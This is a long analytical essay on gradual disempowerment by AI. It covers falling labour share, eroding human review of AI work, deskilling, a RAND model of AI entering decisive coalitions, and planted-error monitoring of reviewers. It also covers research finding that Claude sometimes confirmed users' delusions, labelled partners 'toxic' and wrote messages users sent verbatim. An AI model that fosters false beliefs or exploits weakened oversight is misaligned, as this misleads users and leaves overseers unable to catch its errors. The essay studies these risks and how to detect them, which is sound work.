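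The attack in Kasirzadeh's scenario would be a disaster in any society, so it is hard to tell how much the earlier erosion adds. She also considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more connected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how fast a shock can spread, but not that people could never recover from one.

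She does not discuss how survivors would explain the collapse. Judging by the evidence on news and disasters, they would probably blame the attack, which had a date, a target and perhaps a culprit, rather than the falling trust and disappearing jobs of the years before it. They could then remember the worst outcome of a slow risk as proof that sudden risks are the ones to fear.

A historical case suggests that investigators can identify a gradual change that contributed to a sudden failure. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) compares gradual loss of control to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices fell and recovered within half an hour, briefly erasing almost a trillion dollars. Regulators traced the fall to one very large sale of futures contracts and to the automated trading programs that sold in response. Markets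 had handed so much trading to those programs over several years, and regulators still recognized their part in the crash. But the regulators had detailed trading records, and nobody keeps such records of trust in government.

Slow risks are awkward to analyse with the usual tools, as Chin's method shows. For each catastrophic risk, Chin names a hazard, an event and a consequence. The event for a biological weapon is the release of the agent, but for gradual loss of control it is "AI displaces human labour", which has no single date and could take decades. Chin adds that this risk is hard to prevent at the source, because people want capable general-purpose AI.

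### What the figures show so far

American workers are receiving a smaller share of income than at any time since records began in 1947. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* puts their share at 52.8 per cent for businesses outside farming. It was 53.6 per cent a quarter earlier and has averaged about 55.6 per cent this decade, according to UA.News' *Labor’s share of US output falls to record 52.8%*, citing Fortune. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports 53.0 per cent for the third quarter, also as a record low. That can be right only if the Bureau has since revised the second-quarter figure upwards, so a change of a few tenths of a point means little.

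The Commerce Department measures labour's share differently, as the portion of the country's gross income that goes to pay and benefits. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. Kulveit and colleagues use another series, which they describe as remarkably stable at around 60 per cent for over a century. These levels are not comparable, because each series counts different businesses and kinds of income. But two official measures are at record lows, which makes labour's share look less stable than the paper suggests.

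The rest of the third-quarter data resembles that of the imaginary country. Over the past year, output per hour rose by 2.1 per cent and hourly pay, after inflation, by 1.0 per cent. A quarter earlier, pay had not been keeping up with inflation. In September, layoffs barely changed and job openings rose. Hiring does show signs of weakness. Employers added 584,000 jobs in 2025, down from 2 million in 2024, and when a company never advertises a job, nobody can be interviewed about losing it. But AI is only one possible reason for the weakness. One analyst links slower growth in the labour force to tighter immigration policy.

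The longer record makes it harder to blame AI, because labour's share began falling about two decades before companies had anything like today's AI. In Texas Border Business' *Nonfarm Business Sector Records Lowest Labor Share in Economic History*, the economist Ray Perryman writes that the share was above 64 per cent as late as 2001 and dropped substantially after the recessions of 2001 and 2007–2009. The steep decline since the start of 2025 fits the argument about AI, and Perryman thinks technology is part of the cause, but he offers no way to separate AI from everything else that changed.

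Some of the income that workers lost went to replacing worn-out equipment rather than to owners. Perryman cites an estimate that this cost takes up nearly 17 cents of every dollar of gross income. Computers wear out fast, so a boom in data centres could lower labour's share of gross income even if AI replaced nobody. After allowing for equipment wear and taxes, Perryman puts the share going to profits, interest and rents at 22.6 per cent, up from about 17 per cent in 2000.

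Labour's share is therefore moving in the direction the argument predicts, but it would look much the same if AI had nothing to do with it. Kulveit and colleagues want economists to measure AI's share of output separately from labour's and capital's, and to track how many major corporate decisions AI systems make.

The number of firms that use AI is a weak guide to how much influence people have lost, because a firm whose staff use it to tidy their emails counts the same as one that lets it choose suppliers. The share of work that AI does inside AI companies could give an earlier sign, since those companies have the newest systems and staff who know how to use them. But a programmer who lets AI type the code and still makes the decisions has given up little influence. It would be more worrying if programmers overruled the AI less often, although that could also mean the AI had improved.

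## How human checks on AI can weaken while the rules stay the same

A company can require a person to approve everything its AI produces and follow that rule exactly while its checks get worse, as happened at the benefits office. The office's staff had too many files, and the drafts were mostly right, so approval became routine. They may also lose the ability to check, because people who rarely do the work themselves get less practice at spotting errors in it. Researchers have fairly good evidence on growing volume and routine approval, but much weaker evidence on fading skill.

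### More work than reviewers can read

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and their 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it joins the shared version.

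The company met its target. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as many to review.

The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The share that people commented on also fell, from 39 to 21 per cent. People approved about half without comment throughout.

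These percentages don't show how hard the reviewers were working. Before the target, people commented on about 39 of every 100 pull requests and left 11 unreviewed. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 earlier ones, and people commented on about 65 of them and left about 99 unreviewed, nine times as many. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, and handled the extra work mainly by approving twice as many without comment.

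The effect on code quality is less clear. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they note that such measures miss many defects and provide little evidence about whether the code will be hard to maintain. The company's target counted only merged pull requests, so it reflected the extra output but not the change in who was checking it.

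Reviewers at this company seem to have been a little more careful with AI's work, but there was too much of it. Pull requests labelled as AI-written drew about 9 per cent more human comments than others of similar size by the same developer in the same month, and took about 20 per cent longer to get from first review to a decision. The study covers one company with unlimited AI budgets, so other companies may have seen smaller changes.

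The decline is less uniform in public software projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related projects from 224 organisations on GitHub, a site where developers share code. People reviewed about 80 per cent of the pull requests that had no trace of AI, the same as in early 2024, before AI agents were writing code there. The rate for pull requests with traces of AI was typically about 8 points lower. That gap disappears when every contributor counts equally, however much code they submit, so a few very productive people probably account for it. For one group, which the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024 to below 30 per cent. Because this group's rate was already low in early 2024, AI cannot explain all of the difference between it and other contributors.

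Having AI do the reviewing does not clearly solve the problem of volume either. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) surveyed and interviewed developers. The interviews suggest that teams adopt AI reviewers because they are struggling to keep up, but the survey results don't support the idea that adopting them ends the struggle.

### Why approval becomes routine

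Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. A clerk who would have granted a benefit after reading the file herself may agree with a system's draft refusal. Relying on a system that is nearly always right is often sensible, particularly when time is short. It becomes a bias when the file contains evidence against the system's answer that the clerk would have noticed without the draft. People also agree with a system's answer more often if they see it before forming their own.

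AI agents make this harder to resist because they repeatedly ask for approval while they work. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that the user of an agent must do her own task while also judging whether each of the agent's steps is correct and safe and foreseeing what it might lead to. The agent produces plans, messages and results faster than she can read them. After enough requests she stops paying close attention to what she approves, a condition known as approval fatigue.

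People also take shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers trusted an agent's plan to show what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its automated tests. Both assumptions save a lot of time and are usually right.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of its requests for permission. Most of these requests are probably for harmless commands, so the figure proves little by itself. A test with commands known to be dangerous is more useful. The website Hyrax, relaying Anthropic's figures, reports that testers stopped only 143 of 1,053 such commands, or 13.6 per cent. They stopped about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent once they had answered 50 or more requests.

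An automatic filter stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent, and its performance did not decline over a session. If software catches six times as many dangerous commands as people do, an organisation that insists on human approval may be choosing the worse safeguard, which is a serious argument against worrying about weaker human checks. But Anthropic published the comparison to explain why it was making the filter the default, and the result covers only the kinds of danger its testers thought to include. Someone who understands the work still has to find out what the filter misses.

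The users in Anthropic's data rejected 39 per cent of the plans that the agent proposed, but only 3 per cent of its individual requests. Plans come up less often and have more obvious consequences, so people may still check well when they have a few important things to check. Mitchell and colleagues similarly recommend that an agent finish a whole unit of work, present the changes together, and ask for separate approval only where a decision needs human judgement.

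Mitchell and colleagues also describe how weak checking could make itself worse. Developers often train AI systems on signs of human approval. If tired users approve whatever comes with a short, confident summary, training could reward such summaries, which make it easier to approve without reading. They call this a potential loop and base it on studies of related behaviour, such as the finding that users prefer and trust systems that agree with them. It can happen without anyone intending it, wherever developers measure approval because careful judgement is harder to measure.

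A common objection is that people will adapt, as they did when they learned how far to trust search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they happen. This is a good reason to expect adapting to be harder. Their evidence that heavy AI use damages critical thinking is weaker, since it relies partly on users' own accounts and on an early study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI.

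### Whether people lose the skill to check

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described fading skill as an irony of automation. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operators get, and the less ready they are to take over when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues think that "oversight degrades the overseer" in the same way when people supervise AI agents.

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and a standard measure of how well they look is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that, at the end of 2021, introduced an AI tool for spotting growths. The clinics used the tool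 on some days and not on others, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it.

The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the tool arrived, they found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, they found adenomas in 22.4 per cent of the 648 patients they examined without it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the tool become less motivated and less focused when it is off.

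Other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the clinics could take more patients from their waiting lists. Their total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382 over a similar period. Busier doctors may look less carefully whether or not they have used AI. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex but had no data on how long each doctor spent looking.

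Their results for the AI-assisted examinations are also puzzling. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients with the tool, which was no better than they had done without it a few months earlier. In trials, such tools have generally raised detection by several points. The doctors' skill may have slipped so far that the tool could not make up for it, but it is at least as plausible that the new patients had fewer adenomas or that the extra work affected every examination.

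A newer trial in Norway found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of an AI tool. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before they had the tool, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent after it was removed. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's final rate differed significantly from its first.

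Both studies could be right, because they measured different things. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days while still using it on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the tool is removed. Their trial could have missed a small effect, because some of the less experienced doctors did few examinations in the last phase. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study and treated it as an early signal.

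The Polish situation is more relevant to the benefits office, because a reviewer normally keeps using the AI whose work she checks. The Norwegian result would reassure a manager who wanted to know whether staff could take over again if the software were removed. But all the Norwegian doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began. Mitchell and colleagues worry about people who use AI from their first day and never learn to do the work without it, and neither study included anyone like that.

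### Who decides, and who chooses the options

Checks can also weaken when the participants in a decision change. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) describe this using social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups reach decisions. They look at decisive coalitions, groups that can settle a question if their members agree. A minimal coalition is a decisive one that would lose this power if any member left.

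Suppose a committee of five people decides by majority which refused benefit applications to reopen. Any three members can settle a case, so there are ten minimal coalitions, all of them human. Moon and Boudreaux identify three ways AI could reduce people's control, and each would look different on this committee.

- **People drop out of the decision.** Software takes over most of the work, and the office does not replace two members who retire. Any two of the remaining three can now settle a case, and there are three minimal coalitions where there were ten.
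- **AI joins the deciding group.** The office gives the two empty seats to AI systems. There are again ten minimal coalitions of three, but only one of them consists entirely of people, although people hold three of the five seats. If the two AI systems agree, they need only one person on their side to outvote the other two.
- **AI chooses the options.** All five seats stay with people, but an AI system picks which 50 of the month's 1,000 refusals they see. If it leaves out a wrongful refusal, the committee cannot reopen it, because nobody on the committee knows about it.

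Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are and who belongs to them. The example shows why they need all three, because after the AI systems join, the number and size of the minimal coalitions are the same as at the start and only their membership has changed. When AI chooses the options, even a list of who can outvote whom stays the same, so an office would also have to examine which cases reach the committee.

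Something like this has already begun in software. In the study of code review practices, 25 per cent of respondents used AI to decide which changes within a pull request to focus on, and 13 per cent used it to choose between whole pull requests. That is a sensible response to having too much to read, and reviewers can still open any change. But even careful reviewers are less likely to see a mistake in a change that the AI ranks as unimportant.

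In the RAND model, the process ends with a single minimal coalition that decides everything. This shows how concentrated power has become, but a human dictator would also fit the description, so one has to look at who belongs to the coalition to know whether AI holds that power. The model gives precise terms for things an organisation could count, but it doesn't provide evidence that real institutions are moving in this direction.

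In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux says he would look for warning signs in how often people override the AI's recommendations, how much time they have to decide, and whether the AI handles one task or many. He cares more about the trend than any single reading, because each decision to delegate may make sense on its own. Mitchell and colleagues would also check whether individual reviewers spend less time on each case while approving the same share, and whether they stop asking for more information when the stakes are higher.

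### What the number of overrides can hide

The number of overrides is the easiest of these signs to collect, but it can be misleading. Suppose an AI system drafts 1,000 benefit decisions a month and gets 10 per cent of them wrong. Reviewers catch 60 per cent of the errors. To keep the example simple, assume they never override a correct draft. They then override 60 drafts and miss 40 errors.

Two years later the system is better and gets only 4 per cent wrong. The reviewers, who now rarely find an error, catch just 15 per cent of them, overriding 6 of the 40 and missing 34. The office makes fewer wrong decisions than before, and a manager could reasonably report that the AI has improved and staff rarely need to correct it. If the reviewers had still caught 60 per cent, only 16 errors would have got through.

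Then a change in the law brings in a new kind of case, and the system's error rate goes back to 10 per cent. The reviewers catch 15 of the 100 errors and miss 85, more than twice as many as they missed the last time the error rate was this high. Overrides rise from 6 to 15, which could make it look as if the reviewers have noticed the problem and are dealing with it.

| | At the start | Two years later | After the new kind of case |
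|---|---|---|---|
| AI errors per 1,000 cases | 100 | 40 | 100 |
| Share of errors that reviewers catch | 60% | 15% | 15% |
| Overrides | 60 | 6 | 15 |
| Errors missed | 40 | 34 | 85 |
| Planted errors caught, out of 20 | 12 | 3 | 3 |

The number of overrides equals the number of cases times the AI's error rate times the share of errors that reviewers catch. In 1,000 cases, six overrides could mean a 4 per cent error rate and reviewers who catch 15 per cent of errors, missing 34, or a 1 per cent error rate and reviewers who catch 60 per cent, missing only 4. A manager who knows only the number of overrides cannot tell which is happening.

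Rereading a sample of approved cases would not by itself reveal that human checking had weakened. About 4 in every 100 approved decisions are wrong at the start and about 3 are wrong two years later, so the audit would seem to show improvement. To discover the decline, someone would have to use the sample to estimate the total number of missed errors and compare it with the number of overrides.

The office can test its reviewers directly by planting known errors. Each month it mixes 20 drafts containing deliberate mistakes with the real ones and counts how many the reviewers catch. They would catch about 12 at the start and about 3 two years later. Chance would very rarely produce a drop that large, so the office would learn that its checks had weakened while its results still looked good, before the new kind of case arrived. One month's planted drafts would be too few to calculate the AI's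 own error rate precisely, but a year's worth would give a reasonable estimate.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors, which they call canaries, and suggest that a reviewer who misses them should get a break, a change of task or retraining. The office has to keep a list of the planted drafts and withdraw any that reviewers approve, or it will send out wrong decisions. The planted errors also need to resemble the ones the AI makes. An office that planted only wrong dates would not learn whether its staff could spot a misread medical report. No office can plant examples of a kind of case that does not exist yet.

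Staff may dislike being tested in secret, and Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this monitoring is workplace surveillance that managers could use for other purposes. A clerk whose pay depended on how many planted errors she caught would have good reason to learn what they look like and hurry through the rest of her work.

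## How shared knowledge and judgement could decline unnoticed

The benefits office can test its reviewers with planted errors because it keeps a list of the right answers. Nobody keeps such a list for a whole society, so epistemic degradation, the slow decline of shared knowledge and judgement, is harder to test for. Three separate processes could cause this decline.

People could defer to AI about what is true or what matters. For example, a woman who suspects that her sister is manipulating her might ask a chatbot, and it might agree. If the chatbot is wrong, she will still feel that she got good advice and see no reason to complain.

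The sources that people and AI both rely on could shrink or fill with machine-written text. A programmer who gets an answer from an AI doesn't need to ask on a public forum, so the answer isn't there for the next person. People don't notice the pages that were never written, and machine-written pages usually look like any others.

People could also stop sharing a common set of facts, which some experts call the loss of consensus reality. Two neighbours who read the same newspaper can argue about its report on why their hospital is closing. If each asks a chatbot instead, they may get different explanations and never find out, because neither sees the other's conversation.

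Researchers now have a fair amount of evidence on deference to AI and on the state of public sources, but very little on the loss of shared facts.

### Deferring to AI about beliefs and values

The largest study of deference, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude on its consumer website between 12 and 19 December 2025. The study comes mainly from Anthropic, which makes Claude. Two of its four authors worked there, and the other two had helped to write the paper that named gradual disempowerment.

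They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions go against her values. The definition takes her circumstances as given, so a prisoner who sees his situation clearly and acts on his own values within it isn't disempowered in this sense, while a millionaire can be. Losing a skill doesn't count by itself, so a reviewer who got worse at checking would be disempowered only if she then misjudged what was true or acted against her values.

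A transcript rarely reveals what someone values, so Sharma and colleagues measured situational disempowerment potential, which is whether a conversation is the kind that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Anthropic's summary gives the example of someone deciding whether to leave a job. Claude might mislead them about which other jobs would suit them, lead them to care more about pay than about the creative work they really value, or write a cover letter that they send unchanged even though it doesn't reflect their reasons for applying.

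One AI model filtered out conversations where distortion was hardly relevant, such as most coding requests. A second model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest from "none" to "severe" for each kind of distortion. A conversation counted as severe for beliefs if, for instance, Claude confirmed a delusion. It counted as severe for value judgements if the user systematically left moral questions to Claude, and for actions if the user handed over many decisions in different parts of life.

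| Share of conversations | Beliefs | Value judgements | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild potential | about 1 in 60 | about 1 in 70 | about 1 in 50 |
| Moderate potential | about 1 in 245 | about 1 in 210 | about 1 in 115 |
| Severe potential | about 1 in 1,300 | about 1 in 2,100 | about 1 in 6,000 |
| Signs of actual distortion | about 1 in 2,100 | none found | about 1 in 5,600 |

Severe cases are rare, but many people use chatbots. Sharma and colleagues estimate that if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day and the same rates held, about 76,000 a day would have severe potential for distorted beliefs. The risk varies by topic. About 8 per cent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did about 5 per cent of those on health and on society and culture. The rate was below 1 per cent for software development, the most common topic.

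When Claude encouraged a false belief, it seldom invented the belief and more often agreed too readily with something the user already suspected, in some cases that relatives or intelligence agencies were spying on them. In other conversations it called a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic", or wrote romantic messages that the user seems to have sent word for word. Users usually asked for these judgements and messages, and seldom objected to them.

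Some users who had adopted conspiracy theories went on to end relationships, confront the supposed conspirators or move house. Most of them still held the belief when the conversation ended. People who had sent messages that Claude wrote were more likely to regret it, and some said the message didn't sound like them.

Anthropic generally keeps conversations for only a limited time, but it keeps for longer those that users have rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. To look for a trend, Sharma and colleagues therefore analysed more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10 per cent. Signs of actual distortion also rose that summer, then fell towards the end of the year.

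They could not say why the rate rose. The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it took several months, and a new model would probably have caused a sudden jump. Conversations about the riskiest topics became more common, but the rate also rose within those topics. Users may have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings. Better models may also have given users fewer ordinary failures to complain about, so personal conversations would make up a larger share of those they rated.

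For all three kinds, users gave a thumbs up to conversations with moderate or severe potential more often than to conversations in general. Ratings were below average when a conversation contained signs that someone had acted against their values or taken on value judgements that weren't their own, but still above average when it contained signs that someone had adopted a false belief.

Like the approvals of tired reviewers, these ratings could influence how developers train models. Sharma and colleagues tested this with a preference model, a program that predicts which of several replies people would like best. For 360 invented prompts, choosing the replies it scored highest did not much change how common disempowering answers were. So ordinary training may not make the problem worse, but it doesn't seem to remove it either.

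The study has important limits, most of which Sharma and colleagues state themselves. They mainly measured potential effects, and a user may ignore a flattering reply. They looked at each conversation separately, so they could not follow a person over months. Their results cover one company's product, and other chatbots attract different users and behave differently.

The rarest categories also depend heavily on the accuracy of the AI that did the rating. Its ratings were within one level of a human rater's more than 95 per cent of the time, but that figure counts a "moderate" conversation rated "severe" as a success. The AI found severe potential for distorted beliefs in about 1,140 of 1.5 million conversations (0.076 per cent). If it wrongly gave that rating to one harmless conversation in 2,000, about 750 of those would be mistakes. The process could also miss real cases. The first filter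 dropped roughly a tenth of the conversations it should have kept, and users who later regret something rarely come back to say so. Sharma and colleagues therefore think their figures for actual distortion are probably too low.

### Sources that shrink or fill with machine text

Stack Overflow is a site where programmers answer each other's questions in public. Programmers search its archive, and developers have trained language models on it. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, studied more than two million questions posted there between 2020 and 2025. Basic questions made up about a third of the total before ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and about 7 per cent three years later. Advanced questions rose from 15 to 54 per cent.

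These are shares of a shrinking total, so they don't mean that people ask more hard questions than before. Programmers now seem to take the easy ones to an AI. Questions also shifted away from the subjects programmers had discussed most. Han and colleagues found no such shift between 2019 and 2022, which makes it more likely that AI caused it.

This loss may be smaller than it sounds, because basic questions declined mainly on subjects that programmers had already discussed at length, where a beginner can often find an old answer. On rarely discussed subjects the decline was weaker and could have been chance. But old answers go out of date as software changes, and strangers can't correct a new answer given in a private chat.

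*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) argues that the decline is equally consistent with programmers doing the same reasoning in private chats and company documents. It adds that programmers could spend the time they save on harder problems and publish what they learn. If so, the public archive might benefit.

People do not seem to have stopped asking each other for help on Reddit, a site that hosts thousands of discussion communities. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 26 communities that give practical advice on subjects such as law and personal finance with 90 hobby communities. The hobby communities served as a comparison because a chatbot can't replace posts such as photographs of people's knitting. After ChatGPT came out, posts in the advice communities rose by about 5 per cent relative to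 the hobby ones, and Ibrahim and Zaki rule out a fall of more than 3.4 per cent.

They also checked whether machine-written posts were hiding a loss of human ones. The share of such posts rose only 2 to 3 percentage points more in advice communities than in hobby communities, too little to hide even the smallest decline that earlier researchers reported for Reddit. But the main comparison covers only the first six months after ChatGPT's release, when far fewer people used it. The method could reliably detect only declines of about 14 per cent or more, so the 3.4 per cent limit would have been looser if the estimate had not been positive.

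Ibrahim and Zaki's most useful result may be a warning about slow change in general. They ran the same analysis on 66 dates before ChatGPT existed and found changes as large as those other researchers had blamed on it. Communities where people ask questions for fun had 18 per cent fewer posts than expected after the release, but they had already been shrinking at about that rate for some time, so the drop can't simply be attributed to chatbots.

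Wikipedia has lost some readers to AI. In May 2024 Google began showing AI Overviews, summaries written by a language model, above its search results in the United States. In *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026) compared search-engine visits to about half a million English Wikipedia articles with visits to the same articles in German and French, whose readers mostly did not yet have the summaries. The English articles lost about 5 per cent of these visits, or roughly 100 million a month. Because only about 40 per cent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, the effect on people who saw the summaries was probably larger.

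Someone who reads a correct summary instead of visiting Wikipedia learns the same fact faster, quite possibly from Wikipedia's own text, so fewer visits don't mean that people know less. But volunteers write Wikipedia, and a site with fewer readers may attract fewer of them. The evidence for this concern is thin so far. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026), a study of Wikipedia's first 25 years, describes earlier research on falling page views as only loosely suggestive and the direct effect of language models as still uncertain.

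*Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web* (2026) fits an equation to Wikipedia's growth in new pages. The number representing people's contribution falls from 0.70 before ChatGPT to 0.22 afterwards, while the one for AI rises from almost nothing to 0.96. These numbers come from matching the equation to the totals, without counting which pages people wrote, so a different equation might divide the same growth differently.

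Google's summaries have also helped some sites. Ibrahim and Zaki cite research in which the summaries raised the number of comments in Reddit communities by 12 per cent, perhaps because they often link to Reddit. But according to *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025), fewer readers went directly to news publishers' sites after early 2023, and visits from search engines began to fall after May 2024. Google changed how it ranks pages that August, so the summaries may not be the only cause.

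AI-generated text is becoming more common across the web, while people write less on some sites. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, examined 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that developers use to train language models. They estimate that AI had written or edited text on about 24 per cent of pages by August 2026, up from almost none before 2022. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

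Programs that detect AI text make mistakes, so Visokay and colleagues used two of them and adjusted for their errors. Pages from before 2022 helped with this, because almost none of them can contain AI text, so nearly every flagged one is a false alarm. Their estimate is therefore more reliable than a count of flagged pages.

The share of web pages containing AI text is weak evidence that the pages have got worse. A hair salon that used AI to tidy its list of services has probably misled nobody. Most of the growth in AI text came from sites like that, which few others link to. In August 2026, 27.5 per cent of pages on the least-connected sites contained AI text, against 11.6 per cent on the best-connected ones, which include Wikimedia and the European Union. Government and university sites also had less AI text than commercial ones. Readers who stick to well-known sites therefore see less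 of it than the overall figure suggests, but a new language model may be trained on all of it.

Other counts vary with what researchers include. Visokay and colleagues cite the company Graphite, which found that the share of AI text among newly published English articles hardly changed between early 2025 and early 2026. They also cite an audit of 186,000 articles from 1,500 American newspapers, which detected AI use in about 9 per cent of the articles, mostly in small local papers.

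Readers usually can't tell which texts were written with AI. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) analysed 7,251 medical journal articles. A detector flagged 195 of them as containing AI-generated text, and only six of those disclosed AI use. Nine other articles disclosed AI use but were not flagged, either because their authors had used it lightly or because the detector had missed it.

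### Thinking alike and losing common facts

If millions of people ask the same few AI systems for ideas, their ideas may become more alike. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) review research on this in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* and warn that it could reduce the variety that helps groups solve problems and adapt. People's ideas could become more alike even as they lose common facts. For example, two people could use the same phrases and have the same business ideas while believing different things about why their hospital closed.

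For *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) asked native and non-native English speakers to write metaphors. Some worked alone, some received ideas from an AI, and some thought of their own metaphor and then had an AI help explain it. The metaphors were more alike when the ideas came from the AI. When the AI helped only with the explanation, the metaphors were about as varied as those of people working alone, but the explanations were more alike.

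Independent judges gave higher marks for creativity to writers who had received ideas from the AI. Each writer had a good reason to accept the help, and none could see that the collection had become less varied. Dong and Yakura have so far published the experiment only as a preprint, before review by other researchers, and writing metaphors for a study is very different from running a company or a newspaper. Still, the experiment suggests that the effect depends on whether people think for themselves before they turn to AI.

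The evidence that AI systems all give the same answers is weaker than it first appeared. Jiang and colleagues (2025) described an "Artificial Hivemind" after asking 25 models for a metaphor involving time, 50 times each. They reported that the answers fell into two groups, time as a river and time as a weaver. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 15 newer models and twelve topics. They found many groups of answers for every topic, and time was among the topics with the least variety.

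Schaeffer and colleagues also found problems with the comparison. Jiang and colleagues had compared the similarity of answers to the same request with that of answers to unrelated requests, which naturally have little in common. Answers to the same request often scored as very similar even when they expressed different ideas. Nobody had measured how similar people's answers would be, and people might also compare time to a river. Still, four in five of the new answers about time mentioned a river, and the original answers were more alike than the problem with the comparison could explain. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the wording of the request produced more variety. They conclude that the hivemind is unproven.

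When people all rely on the same source, the group can become worse at finding the truth even if each member becomes better at it. Suppose five colleagues each answer a question correctly 80 per cent of the time, make their mistakes independently, and go with the majority. The group is then right about 94 per cent of the time. If they all take their answer from the same AI instead, and it is right 90 per cent of the time, each colleague becomes more accurate but the group's accuracy falls to 90 per cent, because they all make the same mistakes.

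The group also becomes less likely to notice its mistakes. When most of a group of five independent people are wrong, at least one person almost always disagrees and can ask the others to look again, but nobody disagrees when all five repeat the same AI's answer. The group need not become less accurate, since an AI that was right 97 per cent of the time would beat the original group, and colleagues who worked out their own answers before asking it would keep some of their independence.

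No study seems to directly test whether AI is making people lose their common facts. The nearest evidence is in the Claude conversations, where some users built up elaborate stories about plots against them, each private to the user who told it. Sharma and colleagues also cite an experiment in which people who wrote with the help of an opinionated language model expressed different opinions in their writing. An assistant with a slant could push people towards the same view if most of them used it, while assistants that adapted to each user could push people apart. Researchers would have to compare what different people hear about the same event, and what they believe afterwards, to find out which is happening.

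### Why the people affected are badly placed to notice

A false belief is harder to notice than a change in pay or work habits, because it seems just like a true one to the person who holds it. A worker can compare this year's payslip with last year's, and a clerk who has stopped opening files will know that she has if somebody asks. But a person who discovers that her belief is false no longer holds it, so anyone who can report this harm has already begun to recover from it.

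The ratings that users gave to Claude fit this explanation. People who regretted sending a message had noticed that something was wrong and gave their conversations lower ratings, while people who had adopted a false belief hadn't noticed and gave theirs higher ones. This evidence covers only a small number of people, and an AI judged from the transcripts alone whether their beliefs were false, so it could occasionally have misjudged a true one, such as a user's belief that a colleague was plotting against him.

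Complaints can fall while the harm grows. For example, if 1,000 people pick up a false belief from a chatbot in one year, a fifth of them find out, and half of those complain, the company receives 100 complaints. The next year, 2,000 people might pick up a false belief, but only a twentieth find out because their friends now use the same chatbot. If half of those complain, the company receives 50 complaints and could honestly report that things are improving.

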